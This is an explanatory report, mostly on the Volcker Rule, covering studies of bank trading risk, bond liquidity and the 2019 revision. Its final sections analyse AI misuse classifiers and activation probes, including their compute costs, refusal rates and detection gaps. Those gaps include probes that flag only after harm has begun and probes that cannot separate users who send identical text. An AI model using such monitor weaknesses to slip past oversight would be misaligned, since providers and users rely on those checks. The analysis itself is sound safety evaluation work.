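Falato and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 6.9 and $\gamma$ at −8.4. When shares fell about 1.6% in a week (one standard deviation), a bank lost 11% of its weekly VaR before the rule and gained about 2% after it. For a bank with the sample's average weekly VaR of $73 million, that is a loss of $8 million before and a gain of just under $2 million after. Eleven of the 13 banks fitted this pattern, and the other two had little exposure to the stock market at any time. The economists also searched for the date each bank's exposure changed, without assuming it was April 2014. About half the banks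 changed between April 2014 and the July 2015 deadline, and over 80% had changed within a quarter of that deadline.

Before the rule, the 13 banks' combined trading books gained and lost money as if they contained $8 billion to $11 billion of shares, depending on how the economists scaled the profits. Afterwards, they gained and lost money as if they contained a small bet against shares. In a 65% stock market crash, like the one in the Fed's most severe stress tests, the change would have saved the banks between $6 billion and $9 billion, or 11% to 17% of the capital they had to hold against trading risk. However, $11 billion of shares is only about half a percent of the roughly $2 trillion in their trading books. The banks had closed their openly proprietary desks before the data begin, so the study can't measure the effect of closing them.

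Banks remained exposed to credit spreads and the dollar, with no clear change in either exposure after the rule. When credit spreads widened by a typical weekly amount, banks lost about 5% of VaR, and a typical weekly move in the dollar changed their profits by about 3%. *Banks as regulated traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2025), the later journal version, reports that the total risk of banks' trading books also fell.

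### Reporting as a natural experiment

A fall in risk after 2014 does not prove that the rule caused it. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that market risk from UK banks' trading had also declined since 2008, although Britain had no equivalent ban. American banks were also adapting to new capital and liquidity requirements.

Falato and colleagues separated the rule's effect from other influences by using the staggered dates on which banks had to start reporting their metrics. Banks with at least $50 billion in trading assets and liabilities started in June 2014, those with $25 billion to $50 billion in April 2016, and those with $10 billion to $25 billion in December 2016. So during 2015, a bank with $60 billion was reporting and a bank with $40 billion was not, though the ban applied to both. If calmer markets had made all banks safer, both banks' exposures should have fallen. The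 method, called difference in differences, subtracts the change at the second bank from the change at the first. This removes whatever affected both equally and leaves an estimate of the effect of reporting.

The next table converts the main estimates into losses in the same ordinary bad week for shares, as a percentage of VaR.

| Comparison | Loss before the rule or reporting | Change afterwards | Standard error of the change |
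|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 banks, before and after April 2014 | 11.1 | −13.5 | 4.7 |
| Reporting banks against banks not yet reporting | 4.4 | −9.0 | 4.2 |
| Reporting banks alone | 7.3 | −11.8 | 4.2 |
| Placebo: banks that did not have to report, before and after June 2014 | 1.2 | +3.9 | 3.9 |

Reporting reduced the loss by 9 points, about two-thirds of the total fall. The share is about half when profits are scaled by trading assets. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 17 points. Still, the banks that had to report the metrics cut their exposure more than others under the same ban, even though regulators had set no thresholds for those metrics.

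The placebo test provides little evidence about whether something other than reporting caused the fall, because the placebo banks had almost no exposure to cut. In the test, Falato and colleagues pretended that reporting had begun in June 2014 for banks that did not have to report. These banks did not cut their exposure, which the economists found reassuring because another cause of the fall should have affected them too. But the banks' estimated loss before June 2014 was only 1.2% of VaR, with a standard error of 2.7, which is statistically no different from zero.

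The natural experiment has other weaknesses. Banks had to start reporting at different times depending on their size, and the biggest banks also faced the strictest versions of other reforms. The biggest banks began reporting only three months after the rule took effect, so the effect of reporting is hard to separate from the effect of the ban at the banks that do most of the trading. The groups that started later help separate the two, but there were only 13 banks in total.

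The economists tried to control for the other reforms directly. From January 2015, some of the banks were subject to a new limit on total borrowing and a requirement to hold liquid assets, and some banks failed the Fed's annual stress test. Controlling for the first two reduced the estimated fall after April 2014 from 13.5 points to 11, and controlling for the stress tests hardly changed it. None of these reforms had a statistically significant effect of its own on exposure to shares. The Volcker Rule therefore probably caused a good part of the fall, though it is less certain how much was due to reporting.

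Reporting may also have moved some risk into currencies, where the ban exempts some trading. In the main comparison, the effect of a typical weekly move in the dollar on reporting banks' profits rose by 11 points of VaR, as much as their exposure to shares fell. In other versions of the test, the increase was nearer 5 points.

### Exposure and purpose

Paul Volcker, the former Fed chairman, told senators in 2010 that proprietary trading was like pornography: "you know it when you see it". Falato and colleagues think supervisors can detect it using the metrics on sensitivity to market factors. They argue that traders who serve customers hedge and resell, so their profits should depend little on whether the market rises or falls, whereas proprietary traders usually bet on one or the other.

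This is reasonable as a tendency, but desks A and B from the earlier example held the same bonds for the same forty days and would have contributed the same exposure. A bet on one company's bond that is hedged against the wider market also does not show up in these figures. The seven factors explained only about 3% of the weekly variation in profits when the economists assumed that all 13 banks had the same sensitivities, and about 21% when they studied each bank separately. The rest could include the results of any number of bets on particular securities.

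Banks' exposure may therefore have fallen because they stopped betting on the market or because they held less inventory for their customers. Falato and colleagues prefer the first explanation because banks' trading revenue fell only slightly after the rule and became less variable, which suggests that fees and hedged business replaced some of the profits from riskier trades. Their results make it unlikely that banks kept making large bets on the stock market that examiners failed to notice, but provide much less evidence about traders like desk B.

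The 2018 report by Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund used a cruder measure, trading's share of large banks' revenue, and found that it had not fallen. That share can stay the same even if banks stop betting, because trading revenue includes what they earn by serving customers, and the share also depends on how their other businesses are doing. Suppose a bank earns $3 billion from bets, $7 billion from market making and $40 billion from everything else, so that trading brings in 20% of its revenue. If it stops betting completely, market making grows to $9 billion and the other businesses shrink to $36 billion, trading still brings in 20%. If the bank instead kept betting and lost money on its bets, the share would fall.

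### The cost of selling a downgraded bond

If banks reduced their exposure by holding less inventory, customers in a hurry should have found it harder to sell. *The Volcker Rule and Market-Making in Times of Stress* (Bao, O'Hara and Zhou, 2016) looked at times when many customers have to sell at once. Insurance companies must hold more capital against junk bonds than against safer ones, and usually may not put more than 20% of their assets in them. When a rating agency downgrades a bond to junk, insurers therefore often sell it whatever the price. These sales are a good test because the sellers can't easily wait for a better time.

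Bao and colleagues found 687 corporate bonds, issued by 218 companies, that rating agencies downgraded to junk between January 2006 and March 2016. For the month after each downgrade, they calculated how far the price moved for a given amount traded, excluding trades of $100,000 or less. They compared this price impact with that of bonds already rated BB, the highest junk rating. The table gives the average price movement for a trade of $1 million.

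| Period | Newly downgraded bonds | Other BB bonds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis (January 2006 to June 2007) | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Crisis (July 2007 to April 2009) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| After the crisis (May 2009 to July 2010) | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| After Dodd-Frank (July 2010 to March 2014) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| After the Volcker Rule (April 2014 to March 2016) | 2.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

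After the rule took effect, the extra cost of selling a newly downgraded bond rose from about $7,000 to $16,000 per $1 million, close to its level in the financial crisis. The increase was still statistically significant after controlling for the bonds' age, size and maturity and for general market conditions. The evidence was weaker, significant only at the 10% level, with a different measure of trading costs or with July 2015 as the starting date.

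They also had data identifying the dealer in each trade, so they could compare dealers covered by the rule with those outside it. A dealer can avoid holding inventory by lining up a buyer before it accepts a customer's bonds. The researchers counted a trade as prearranged if the dealer offset it within a minute. At covered dealers, prearranged trades stayed at around 15% of volume from the start of the crisis until the rule, then rose to almost 23%. At the other dealers, they fell from nearly half to 29% over the whole ten years. The covered dealers also tied up less of their own money. Compared with the period before the crisis, they took on about $10 million less inventory in an average downgraded bond in each period up to March 2014, and $20 million less after that.

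New capital requirements could have produced the same caution. If they had, banks that had trouble with the Fed's stress test should have cut their inventories most, because they were shortest of capital. But banks that passed cut theirs by $4.5 million per bond after the rule took effect, compared with $2.6 million for banks that failed or passed only conditionally. This is good evidence that the Volcker Rule mattered, though it does not rule out every other regulation as a cause.

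In AFR (2017), its reply to the study, Americans for Financial Reform called the sample tiny and unrepresentative. The study covered 687 bonds over eleven years, while about 8,000 different corporate bonds trade on a typical day. The group also considered newly downgraded bonds especially dangerous for banks to hold, which would mean that banks' reluctance to buy them is no loss. The first objection limits how widely the results apply but doesn't undermine them, since Bao and colleagues chose downgrades to study markets under stress. A more serious problem is that the last period includes the junk bond sell-off in which Thomas Malafronte made his profit at Goldman Sachs. If that sell-off hit newly downgraded bonds unusually hard, Bao and colleagues will have attributed some of its effect to the rule. The downgrades in that period also came from only 55 companies.

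The researchers did not weigh these costs against the benefit of safer banks. Duffie predicted in 2012 that banks would become less willing to take large blocks from customers, and for these bonds he seems to have been right.

### Trading on ordinary days

Trebbi and Xiao (2019), in *Regulation and Market Liquidity*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion about the market as a whole. They examined many measures of liquidity (how easily and cheaply investors can trade) for corporate and Treasury bonds. Banks had started adapting long before the rule took effect, so Trebbi and Xiao tested for structural breaks (lasting changes in the level or trend of a series) without assuming when any would occur. For example, one can test for a break in trading costs by splitting the series at each possible date and checking whether separate averages before and after that date fit much better than one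 average throughout.

*Regulation and Market Liquidity* used four estimation methods and also matched corporate bonds to their main underwriters, the banks that had first sold the bonds to investors and that made markets in them. It found no lasting deterioration in liquidity in the years when regulators were introducing the Dodd-Frank Act and the new capital rules, and the shifts it recorded were often improvements. Bao and colleagues noted that the data in an early version of the paper stopped at the end of 2014, only nine months after the Volcker Rule took effect.

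The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. In Bao and colleagues' figures, the price impact for BB bonds that had not just been downgraded was 0.8% both before and after the rule. Trading became more expensive only for bonds that many investors were trying to sell at the same time. Those bonds are a small part of the market, so an average over all bonds could easily hide the increase. The average cost of completed trades also doesn't include the time sellers spend waiting. If a dealer agrees to buy a bond only once it has found another buyer, the seller may get a good price but loses the immediacy a market maker is supposed to provide.

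*The effects of the Volcker rule on corporate bond trading* (Allahrakha and colleagues, 2019), a study from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, used an exemption within the rule to isolate its effect. Banks that underwrite a new bond may hold and trade it while they sell it to investors, but capital requirements and other regulations still apply. If a bank trades differently under the exemption, the Volcker Rule is more likely to be the cause than those other regulations. The study tried to control for other reforms more directly than Bao and colleagues could with stress test results. Falato and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as finding that investors' trading costs rose. That supports Bao and colleagues on the cause and suggests that the harm was not confined to downgraded bonds.

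### Where the risk went

A bank that shrinks its trading book does not necessarily take less risk. *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* (Keppo and Korte, 2016) compared US banks with large trading books, which the rule would affect most, with other banks before and after Congress passed the Act in 2010. The affected banks reduced their trading books relative to total assets 2.34% more than the others did. Their overall risk did not fall more than other banks' did, because the returns on their assets became riskier. Keppo and Korte found some evidence that their trading became riskier and that they hedged their banking business less.

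VoxEU's *Full compliance?*, the researchers' summary of an earlier version of their paper, reports that trading profits at the affected banks began to move more closely with profits from lending and other banking business. Keppo and Korte took this as a sign that the banks were using less of their trading to hedge that business. As an invented example, suppose banking profits have a standard deviation of $100 million, trading profits have one of $40 million, and the correlation between them is −0.5 because trading partly hedges the banking business. By the same arithmetic as for JPMorgan's loans and hedges, total risk is $87 million. If the bank halves its trading risk to $20 million but stops hedging, so that the correlation becomes 0.2, total risk rises to $106 million, even though a supervisor who looked only at the trading desks would see risk fall by half.

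Keppo and Korte studied how banks reacted to the announcement of the rule, before the agencies had settled its details and before banks had to report metrics. Falato and colleagues' data start in 2013, so banks may have kept up their risk at first and reduced it once supervisors were watching. The 2025 version of Falato and colleagues' study found no evidence that the risk had moved to other bank activities. That study deserves more weight on the effects of the final rule because it used far more detailed trading data from the years when the rule was in force. Keppo and Korte's result is still a reason to measure a bank's total risk as well as the part that the rule restricts.

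Some business also left the covered banks. In Bao and colleagues' sample, dealers outside the rule handled 7% of customers' trading in newly downgraded bonds before the financial crisis and almost a quarter after the rule took effect. They also committed more of their own money to these bonds. Their share had been growing gradually for years, so the rule can't explain all of the shift. In 2016 the researchers wrote that these dealers had stepped in but had not yet made up for the banks' retreat. The published version, *The Volcker Rule and corporate bond market making in times of stress* (Bao, O'Hara and Zhou, 2018), states more bluntly that they had not offset it. Keppo and Korte noted that hedge funds' assets were rising as banks' trading books shrank, though money could have flowed into the funds for many other reasons.

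Americans for Financial Reform expected this shift to make the financial system safer, while Duffie feared it would make the system more fragile. Which prediction was right depends on how much the outside dealers and hedge funds borrowed to finance their new positions and how much of that money came from banks. The studies of bond prices and bank profits did not measure either amount.

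## The 2019 revision and limits set by the banks

The agencies rewrote the 2013 rule while economists were still measuring its effects. They proposed changes in July 2018 and published the final version in November 2019, giving banks until 1 January 2021 to comply. They kept the ban and the test of expected customer demand (RENTD) because Congress had put both in the statute, but they changed how a bank could satisfy the test, what it had to report and which positions the ban covered.

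### Why the agencies changed the test

In the release accompanying the revision, the CFTC and the other agencies called the 2013 standards complex and costly. They also thought the standards lacked "bright line conditions" for identifying permitted market making. Some banks had told the agencies that even after complex and intensive analyses of customer demand, they could not be sure their genuine market making would qualify as permitted.

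In the earlier example of a corporate bond desk, the same fifty weeks of customer purchases could support a limit of $40 million, $75 million or $110 million. A more thorough study would have described those purchases more accurately, but the bank still would not have known which limit an examiner would accept. Some banks added that past demand can be a poor guide to what customers will want next.

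An unclear rule can help a supervisor, because a bank that doesn't know exactly what is prohibited will avoid trades that might be. But it also deters honest market makers, and the agencies worried that the uncertainty was discouraging business that Congress had meant to allow. They therefore dropped the requirement to support RENTD with a demonstrable analysis of past demand, except when a bank wants to raise a limit.

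### How the presumption of compliance works

In place of that analysis, the agencies offered banks a presumption of compliance. They treat a desk as meeting RENTD if it keeps within suitable limits that the bank has set, unless the regulator rebuts the presumption. Banks of any size may use it, and it works in six steps:

1. The bank sets limits for the desk. As in 2013, these must address the amount, types and risks of its market-making positions, the instruments it may use to manage risk, its exposure to risk factors, and how long it may hold an instrument. The bank must design the limits not to exceed RENTD, allowing for how easily the instruments trade.
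2. The bank enforces the limits. While it does so, the agencies presume that the desk's purchases and sales satisfy RENTD.
3. If the desk exceeds a limit or the bank wants to raise one, much the same procedure applies as in 2013, including a demonstrable analysis and an independent review of any increase.
4. The bank records every breach and every increase, and gives the records to its regulator on request.
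5. Supervisors review the limits on an ongoing basis.
6. The regulator can rebut the presumption if it determines, from all the relevant facts, that the desk's activity is not in fact designed to stay within RENTD. It must explain this to the bank in writing. The bank normally has thirty days to respond, and loses its right to object if it doesn't. The regulator then gives its decision in writing.

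The agencies made some allowance for derivatives, since a cap on inventory makes little sense for a desk that trades only swaps. Such a desk can satisfy the first step with limits on its exposure to risk factors, as long as the bank bases those limits on customer demand.

A bank's systems can check every evening whether a desk is within its limits, which is much easier than checking whether its inventory matches future demand. But a supervisor who asks whether the limits themselves match demand faces the same difficulty. The trade body SIFMA wanted the presumption to cover limits set in a manner agreed with the bank's on-site examiner, but the final rule has no such condition. Such an agreement would have given banks more certainty, but it would also have made it awkward for the examiner to challenge the resulting limits later.

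### Whether banks can police their own limits

If a bank sets its limits high enough, the presumption can protect bets as well as market making. *The Key Changes That Seriously Weaken the Volcker Rule Detailed Here*, an August 2019 fact sheet from Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, compares the limits to those on a credit card. Staying within a card's limit doesn't show what the money was spent on. The fact sheet also points out that banks had risk limits before the 2008 crisis, yet Morgan Stanley lost more than $9 billion.

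The release records similar objections from the Volcker Alliance, a non-profit that Paul Volcker founded. The Alliance thought the presumption would reward aggressive banks that set their limits too high. The Alliance and Senator Merkley both warned that, without a demonstrable analysis, the agencies would find it harder to show that a bank had set its limits wrongly. Americans for Financial Reform added that figures on limit usage could not replace the analysis, because they don't show how a desk's inventory compares with what customers want.

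The agencies replied that a bank must still design its limits around RENTD, so it cannot take as much risk as it likes. They also argued that supervisory review would stop banks from setting limits too high, and that examiners would find it simpler to focus on how banks set and enforced their limits.

The first reply is correct, and Better Markets exaggerates banks' freedom to raise their limits. Its fact sheet quotes the condition that a bank follow written procedures but omits the next words, which require demonstrable analysis and independent review of an increase. The second reply depends entirely on the examiners. In 2017 the Fed could fault Deutsche Bank's demonstrable analyses without estimating customer demand itself. An examiner who thinks a limit is too high now has to show it from other evidence.

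Rebutting the presumption will sometimes be easy. For Desk C in the earlier example, a supervisor could point out that the limit was $320 million, though customers traded only $10 million with the desk in sixty days. The bond desk's $110 million limit would be much harder to challenge, because customers did buy that much in one of the fifty weeks. The presumption matters most for limits like this one, where a trader has tens of millions of dollars of room to bet and the bank has a reasonable argument for the limit.

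The kind of limit matters too. BB&T, a regional bank, suggested including limits on holding periods, position sizes and inventory turnover. These reflect customers' demand better than risk limits, which a trader can satisfy by hedging. Suppose a trader buys $200 million of one company's bonds as a bet and hedges them against interest rates and the wider credit market. The desk's VaR may barely rise, but a limit on the amount of bonds would stop the purchase. The final rule partly addresses this concern, since its list includes the amount of a desk's positions and how long it holds them.

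### Why banks don't have to report every breach

The 2018 proposal would have required a bank to notify its regulator promptly whenever a desk exceeded or raised a limit. Only two commenters supported this. One thought notices would help to catch a rogue trader at a bank with weak controls, and the other thought they would make the rule harder to evade. Others said that so many notices would add little to what examiners could already find out. They also feared that traders would become reluctant to ask for an increase even when they needed one to serve customers. Better Markets and several banks objected that banks would set their limits high to avoid sending notices.

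Suppose a bank has 100 desks, and ordinary customer business pushes each desk past its limit in one week out of ten. The bank would send about 520 notices a year. Doubling every limit might avoid nearly all of them, with no downside for the bank unless a supervisor objected. If desks that bet exceed the original limits in four weeks out of ten, a breach has a likelihood ratio of 4 as evidence of betting, and the supervisor would lose that evidence if no desk ever exceeded the new limits.

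The agencies accepted that desks will sometimes exceed a well-chosen limit, and settled for records they could request instead of notices. They estimated that a bank would make an average of forty such records a year, each taking fifteen minutes. More notices might not have helped, since OCC examiners did not follow up the breaches that JPMorgan disclosed in 2012, but examiners who have to request records need a reason to do so.

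Banks still had an incentive to set high initial limits after the agencies dropped the notices. A bank can start with a high limit without a demonstrable analysis of customer demand, but to raise a low limit later it needs that analysis, an independent review and a record that an examiner may ask to see. The agencies could have corrected this imbalance by requiring the same analysis when a bank first sets a limit.

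### Fewer metrics, with more of the raw data

The agencies also cut down the metrics, partly because of the defects that five years of reports had exposed. They estimated that the changes would reduce the number of data items by 67% and total data volume by about 94%.

| Metric in the 2013 rule | What banks report under the 2019 rule |
|---|---|
| Risk and position limits and usage | The same, renamed "internal limits and usage" |
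| Risk factor sensitivities | Nothing |
| VaR and stressed VaR | VaR only |
| Comprehensive profit and loss attribution | The same, without the separate volatility figures |
| Inventory turnover | The value of the desk's positions each day |
| Inventory aging | Nothing, apart from any limits the bank sets on age |
| Customer-facing trade ratio | The number and value of each day's transactions with customers, non-customers and other desks in the same group |

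With daily positions and transaction volumes, supervisors can calculate turnover or the share of customer trades over any period they like. They can also see trades between desks in the same bank, which banks used to classify in different ways. Only desks that rely on the market-making exemption, or on a similar one for underwriting new securities, have to report these two metrics. SIFMA wanted to keep inventory turnover, and warned that daily positions could produce false positives because inventory moves with expected demand. That risk seems manageable, since a supervisor can average out the daily movements. (Desks A and B would still report identical figures.)

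The loss of inventory aging is more serious for bonds than for derivatives, for which the agencies had found the metric uninformative. A supervisor can still estimate how long a desk holds its bonds on average:

$$\text{average holding period}\approx\frac{\text{average inventory}}{\text{average daily sales}}$$

Suppose a desk always holds $60 million of bonds and sells $9 million a day. Its average holding period is just under seven trading days, which looks like brisk market making. But the desk could be selling and replacing $45 million of bonds every five days while keeping the other $15 million as a long-term bet. An aging schedule would have shown the $15 million growing older. Without that schedule, the supervisor will now notice only if the bank has set a limit on the age of positions and reports how close the desk is to it, or if an examiner asks.

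The 2019 revision dropped risk factor sensitivities, a metric that the Fed economists Falato, Iercosan and Zikes thought supervisors could use to detect proprietary trading. Supervisors could still estimate a desk's exposure to the stock market from its daily profits, which banks still report. Those economists used the same method to estimate the exposure of banks, but supervisors would take longer to see a change this way than with the sensitivities.

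Supervisors also get the data later. The largest banks used to report within ten days of the end of each month. All reporting banks now have thirty days from the end of each quarter, and the agencies expected the extra time to reduce errors. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit in mid-January 2012. Figures showing this would have been due by 10 February under the monthly schedule, but not until 30 April under the quarterly one. By then the portfolio's net size had tripled. Likewise, a supervisor may not learn from the metrics that a bank has raised a limit until almost four months later.

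### Which banks report and which positions count

A bank now has to report metrics only if it has at least $20 billion in trading assets and liabilities, up from $10 billion. The annual attestation by the chief executive and the full compliance programme also apply only to these banks. Banks with somewhat less trading can add the rule's requirements to their existing policies. The agencies presume that banks with the least trading comply with the rule, but can withdraw that presumption if they find a bank doing prohibited proprietary trading.

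Banks below the new threshold do only about 7% of the US trading that the rule covers, so the saving in paperwork seems worth the risk. The new threshold may still do a little harm, because the Fed economists' natural experiment suggested that banks reduced their exposure to the stock market when they began to report, and some of the banks that began in 2016 no longer have to.

The agencies also abolished the 2013 presumption that a position held for fewer than sixty days was for short-term trading, and so fell under the ban. The OCC's *Volcker Rule* (2019), a bulletin to the banks it supervises, explains that they replaced it with a presumption that a position held for sixty days or more is not for short-term trading. A forty-day holding, like those of desks A and B, creates no presumption either way. But a trader who waits until day sixty can gain a presumption in the bank's favour.

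The largest banks no longer face the test of short-term intent. If a bank is subject to the capital rules for market risk, those rules now determine which of its positions the ban covers, apart from positions that a registered dealer takes in its dealing business. Other banks may choose the same approach. Better Markets objects that the capital rules may miss some speculative positions because they apply to positions that banks themselves identify as trading. The agencies considered replacing the judgment about intent with an accounting test, based on whether a bank records a position at fair value (roughly its current market price), but did not adopt it.

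Martin Gruenberg, a director of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, dissented from the final rule. In a passage quoted by Better Markets, he estimated that the revision removed about 25% of financial instruments from the ban at bank holding companies and about 46% at the banks they own. By these figures, the agencies did more than tidy up the rule. The figures measure how much the ban's coverage shrank, but not how many of the excluded positions were bets.

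### Decisions based on secret data

Much of the evidence for the revision came from metrics that the public had never seen. Five groups, including Better Markets, Americans for Financial Reform and the Volcker Alliance, told the agencies it was inappropriate to amend the metrics without disclosing the information already collected. Each bank knew its own figures, but without that information outsiders could not comment knowledgeably on whether inventory aging was useless for derivatives, or whether the 2013 limits had forced genuine market makers to turn customers away.

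Schiff (2020), in *The Volcker Rule in Practice*, surveyed the public comments on the rule and described a "shocking scarcity of data" about its effectiveness. Schiff argues that this gap helped fill the debate with charged rhetoric and unbalanced feedback, even though the changes were fairly modest. Gruenberg's figures make it hard to accept that the changes to the ban's coverage were modest, but Schiff is surely right that people argue less usefully when only one side has the data.

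There are legitimate reasons for secrecy. Information about a bank's current positions is commercially valuable, and other traders could use it to trade against the bank. According to the release, freedom of information law lets the agencies withhold trade secrets and the contents of examination reports. Publishing normal readings for each market could also help a speculating trader imitate a market maker.

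These reasons don't justify withholding everything. The agencies could publish the range of turnover among all corporate bond desks after two years, when the positions would have little commercial value. In markets with only a few dealers, they would have to combine more desks to avoid identifying a bank. A dishonest trader would probably gain little from the published range, since banks already know how their own market-making desks trade.

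### The rule in December 2026

The 2019 version of the Volcker Rule still governs banks' trading. US agencies need permission from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to keep collecting information, and in 2026 the OCC asked to renew its permission to collect it under the rule. The OCC's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published on 30 April as Federal Register notice 2026-08405, invited comments until 1 June. In its *Supporting Statement* for the renewal, the OCC lists no change in the burden on banks and promises to keep the data confidential as far as the law permits. It also records that nobody commented on an earlier notice in February, despite the arguments of 2018.

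The OCC expects 14 banks to send it metrics, not counting banks that belong to a holding company, which the Fed includes in its own estimates. Each quarterly report takes about 41 hours. At the OCC's estimate of $131.10 an hour, reporting costs a bank with at least $20 billion in trading assets and liabilities roughly $21,500 a year. Even if that figure leaves out some of the cost of the underlying systems, the cost is probably low enough for the agencies to ask for an aging schedule for bonds again.

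No agency appears to have proposed changes to the trading provisions by early December 2026, but changes to other rules may affect them. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) reports that in March the banking agencies proposed new capital requirements for banks with significant trading activity, among others. The capital rules for market risk help determine which of the largest banks' positions the ban covers, as they did under the 2013 rule. If the agencies change which positions count as trading under those rules, they could also change which positions the ban covers, unless they adjust the Volcker Rule at the same time.

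A rule from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, in force since 2 November, directs bank supervision towards large financial risks and away from minor paperwork problems, according to PolicyRisk's *Banks to Keep Filing Same Old Trading Reports, Yawn* (2026). Examiners who apply the same priorities to the Volcker Rule may spend less time checking how banks justify their limits, although the presumption of compliance depends on those checks.

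## Classifiers that judge a single AI exchange

An AI provider can act sooner than a bank supervisor, who may see a trading desk's figures months after the trades. The provider has a user's request before its model answers, and it can stop the answer halfway through. To intervene in time, it needs a tool fast enough to check every exchange, meaning a request and the model's reply. The usual tool is a classifier, a model that scores text for signs of a given kind of harm. The provider flags any exchange that scores above a threshold it sets.

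### What each kind of screen can see

An input classifier scores only the request, before the model replies. An output classifier scores the reply as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the provider can stop the reply partway through. An output classifier examines what the user would receive, but a reply such as "yes, then repeat step two on the other server" means little without the request. Some providers therefore now use an exchange classifier, which scores the request and reply together.

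These classifiers are often language models themselves. A provider can train one for the task, or it can use an ordinary language model as a judge by giving it a written policy. This judge is easy to update, because the provider only has to edit the policy. But it uses a lot of compute, because it must process text that the main model has already processed. The compute needed grows quickly when the main model works as an agent, running commands and using tools over a long session that the judge has to check repeatedly.

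A probe avoids most of that cost. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a very small classifier that looks for patterns of harm in those numbers. The model has to compute them anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

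$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot a_t+b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small language model would need about 8 billion. But only someone running the main model has its activations, and each new model needs a new probe.

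A probe can separate two users with different purposes only if their conversations differ somewhere, because the model computes its activations from text: the user's words, the earlier conversation, and any files or tool results. If the penetration tester and the intruder from the earlier example send identical text, the model's activations will be the same for both, apart from chance differences in its replies. The likelihood ratio is then 1, as it was for the metrics of desks A and B.

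### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described Anthropic's first published version, which paired an input classifier with an output classifier. The researchers started with a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the rules permitted explaining high-school chemistry and restricted purifying certain chemicals. The researchers then had a language model without the usual safety training write example requests and replies for each category. They translated and paraphrased these examples to add variety, and trained the classifiers on the results along with ordinary harmless requests.

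The 2025 classifiers raised the share of real queries that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million queries. They also increased the computing power needed to run it by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues' design has two stages. A linear probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate language model, trained as an exchange classifier, scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

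$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of harm, so zero means an even chance and a negative score means the exchange is probably harmless. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. A system that refused everything above zero would let this exchange through, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

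The second stage lets the provider use a probe that raises many false alarms. This probe flagged more harmless science requests than the language-model classifiers did. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that began in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

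The researchers compared four designs, all meant to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers, as in 2025 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

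The 2025 design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The latest one adds less than 1%, which fits the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

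Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes every refusal, even any that were justified. The system therefore wrongly refused at most 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic has since extended the design to cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, a probe escalates any traffic that looks related to cybersecurity, and a trained language model helps decide whether to block it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind also uses a probe as its first stage.

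### Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection AI described Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors its language model Beam. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained Iris on 52,387 traces, or records of whole sessions with an AI agent (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Just over half of the traces came from deployment, a third came from an automated system that posed as a user and tried to get agents to misbehave, and the rest came from two outside vendors.

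Iris differs from Anthropic's probe in two ways. It keeps a running summary of the conversation, updated at every token, so its score also reflects earlier messages. The researchers also labelled each conversation in chunks, instead of giving it one label. Each chunk is a single request, action or explanation. The training data contained 1,041,072 labelled chunks, about 22% of them harmful.

The researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of the harmless traces in a held-out validation set. On separate test traces, Iris detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. A text monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 as a judge detected 72.7%, with its threshold set the same way.

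That comparison overstates Iris's advantage at this setting, because Iris also flagged 10.83% of the harmless test chunks, against 7.21% for Kimi K3. A flag from Iris was therefore slightly weaker evidence that a chunk was harmful (a likelihood ratio of 8.6 against 10.1). The two were almost equal at recognising that a trace contained harm somewhere, at 94.1% for Iris and 92.6% for Kimi K3. But Iris had a clear lead at a stricter threshold, where it detected 65.0% of harmful chunks against Kimi K3's 27.7%, with false positive rates of 1.59% and 0.85% respectively.

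Iris's main strength is finding where in a session the harm occurs, which a provider needs to know to stop one action without ending the whole session. But in 795 of the 2,828 harmful test traces, Iris raised its first flag only after the first harmful chunk. Text monitors did better than Iris on isolated requests when the researchers allowed few false positives. They also raised fewer false alarms on ordinary programming work. Iris flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although it scored whole sessions instead of monitoring them continuously.

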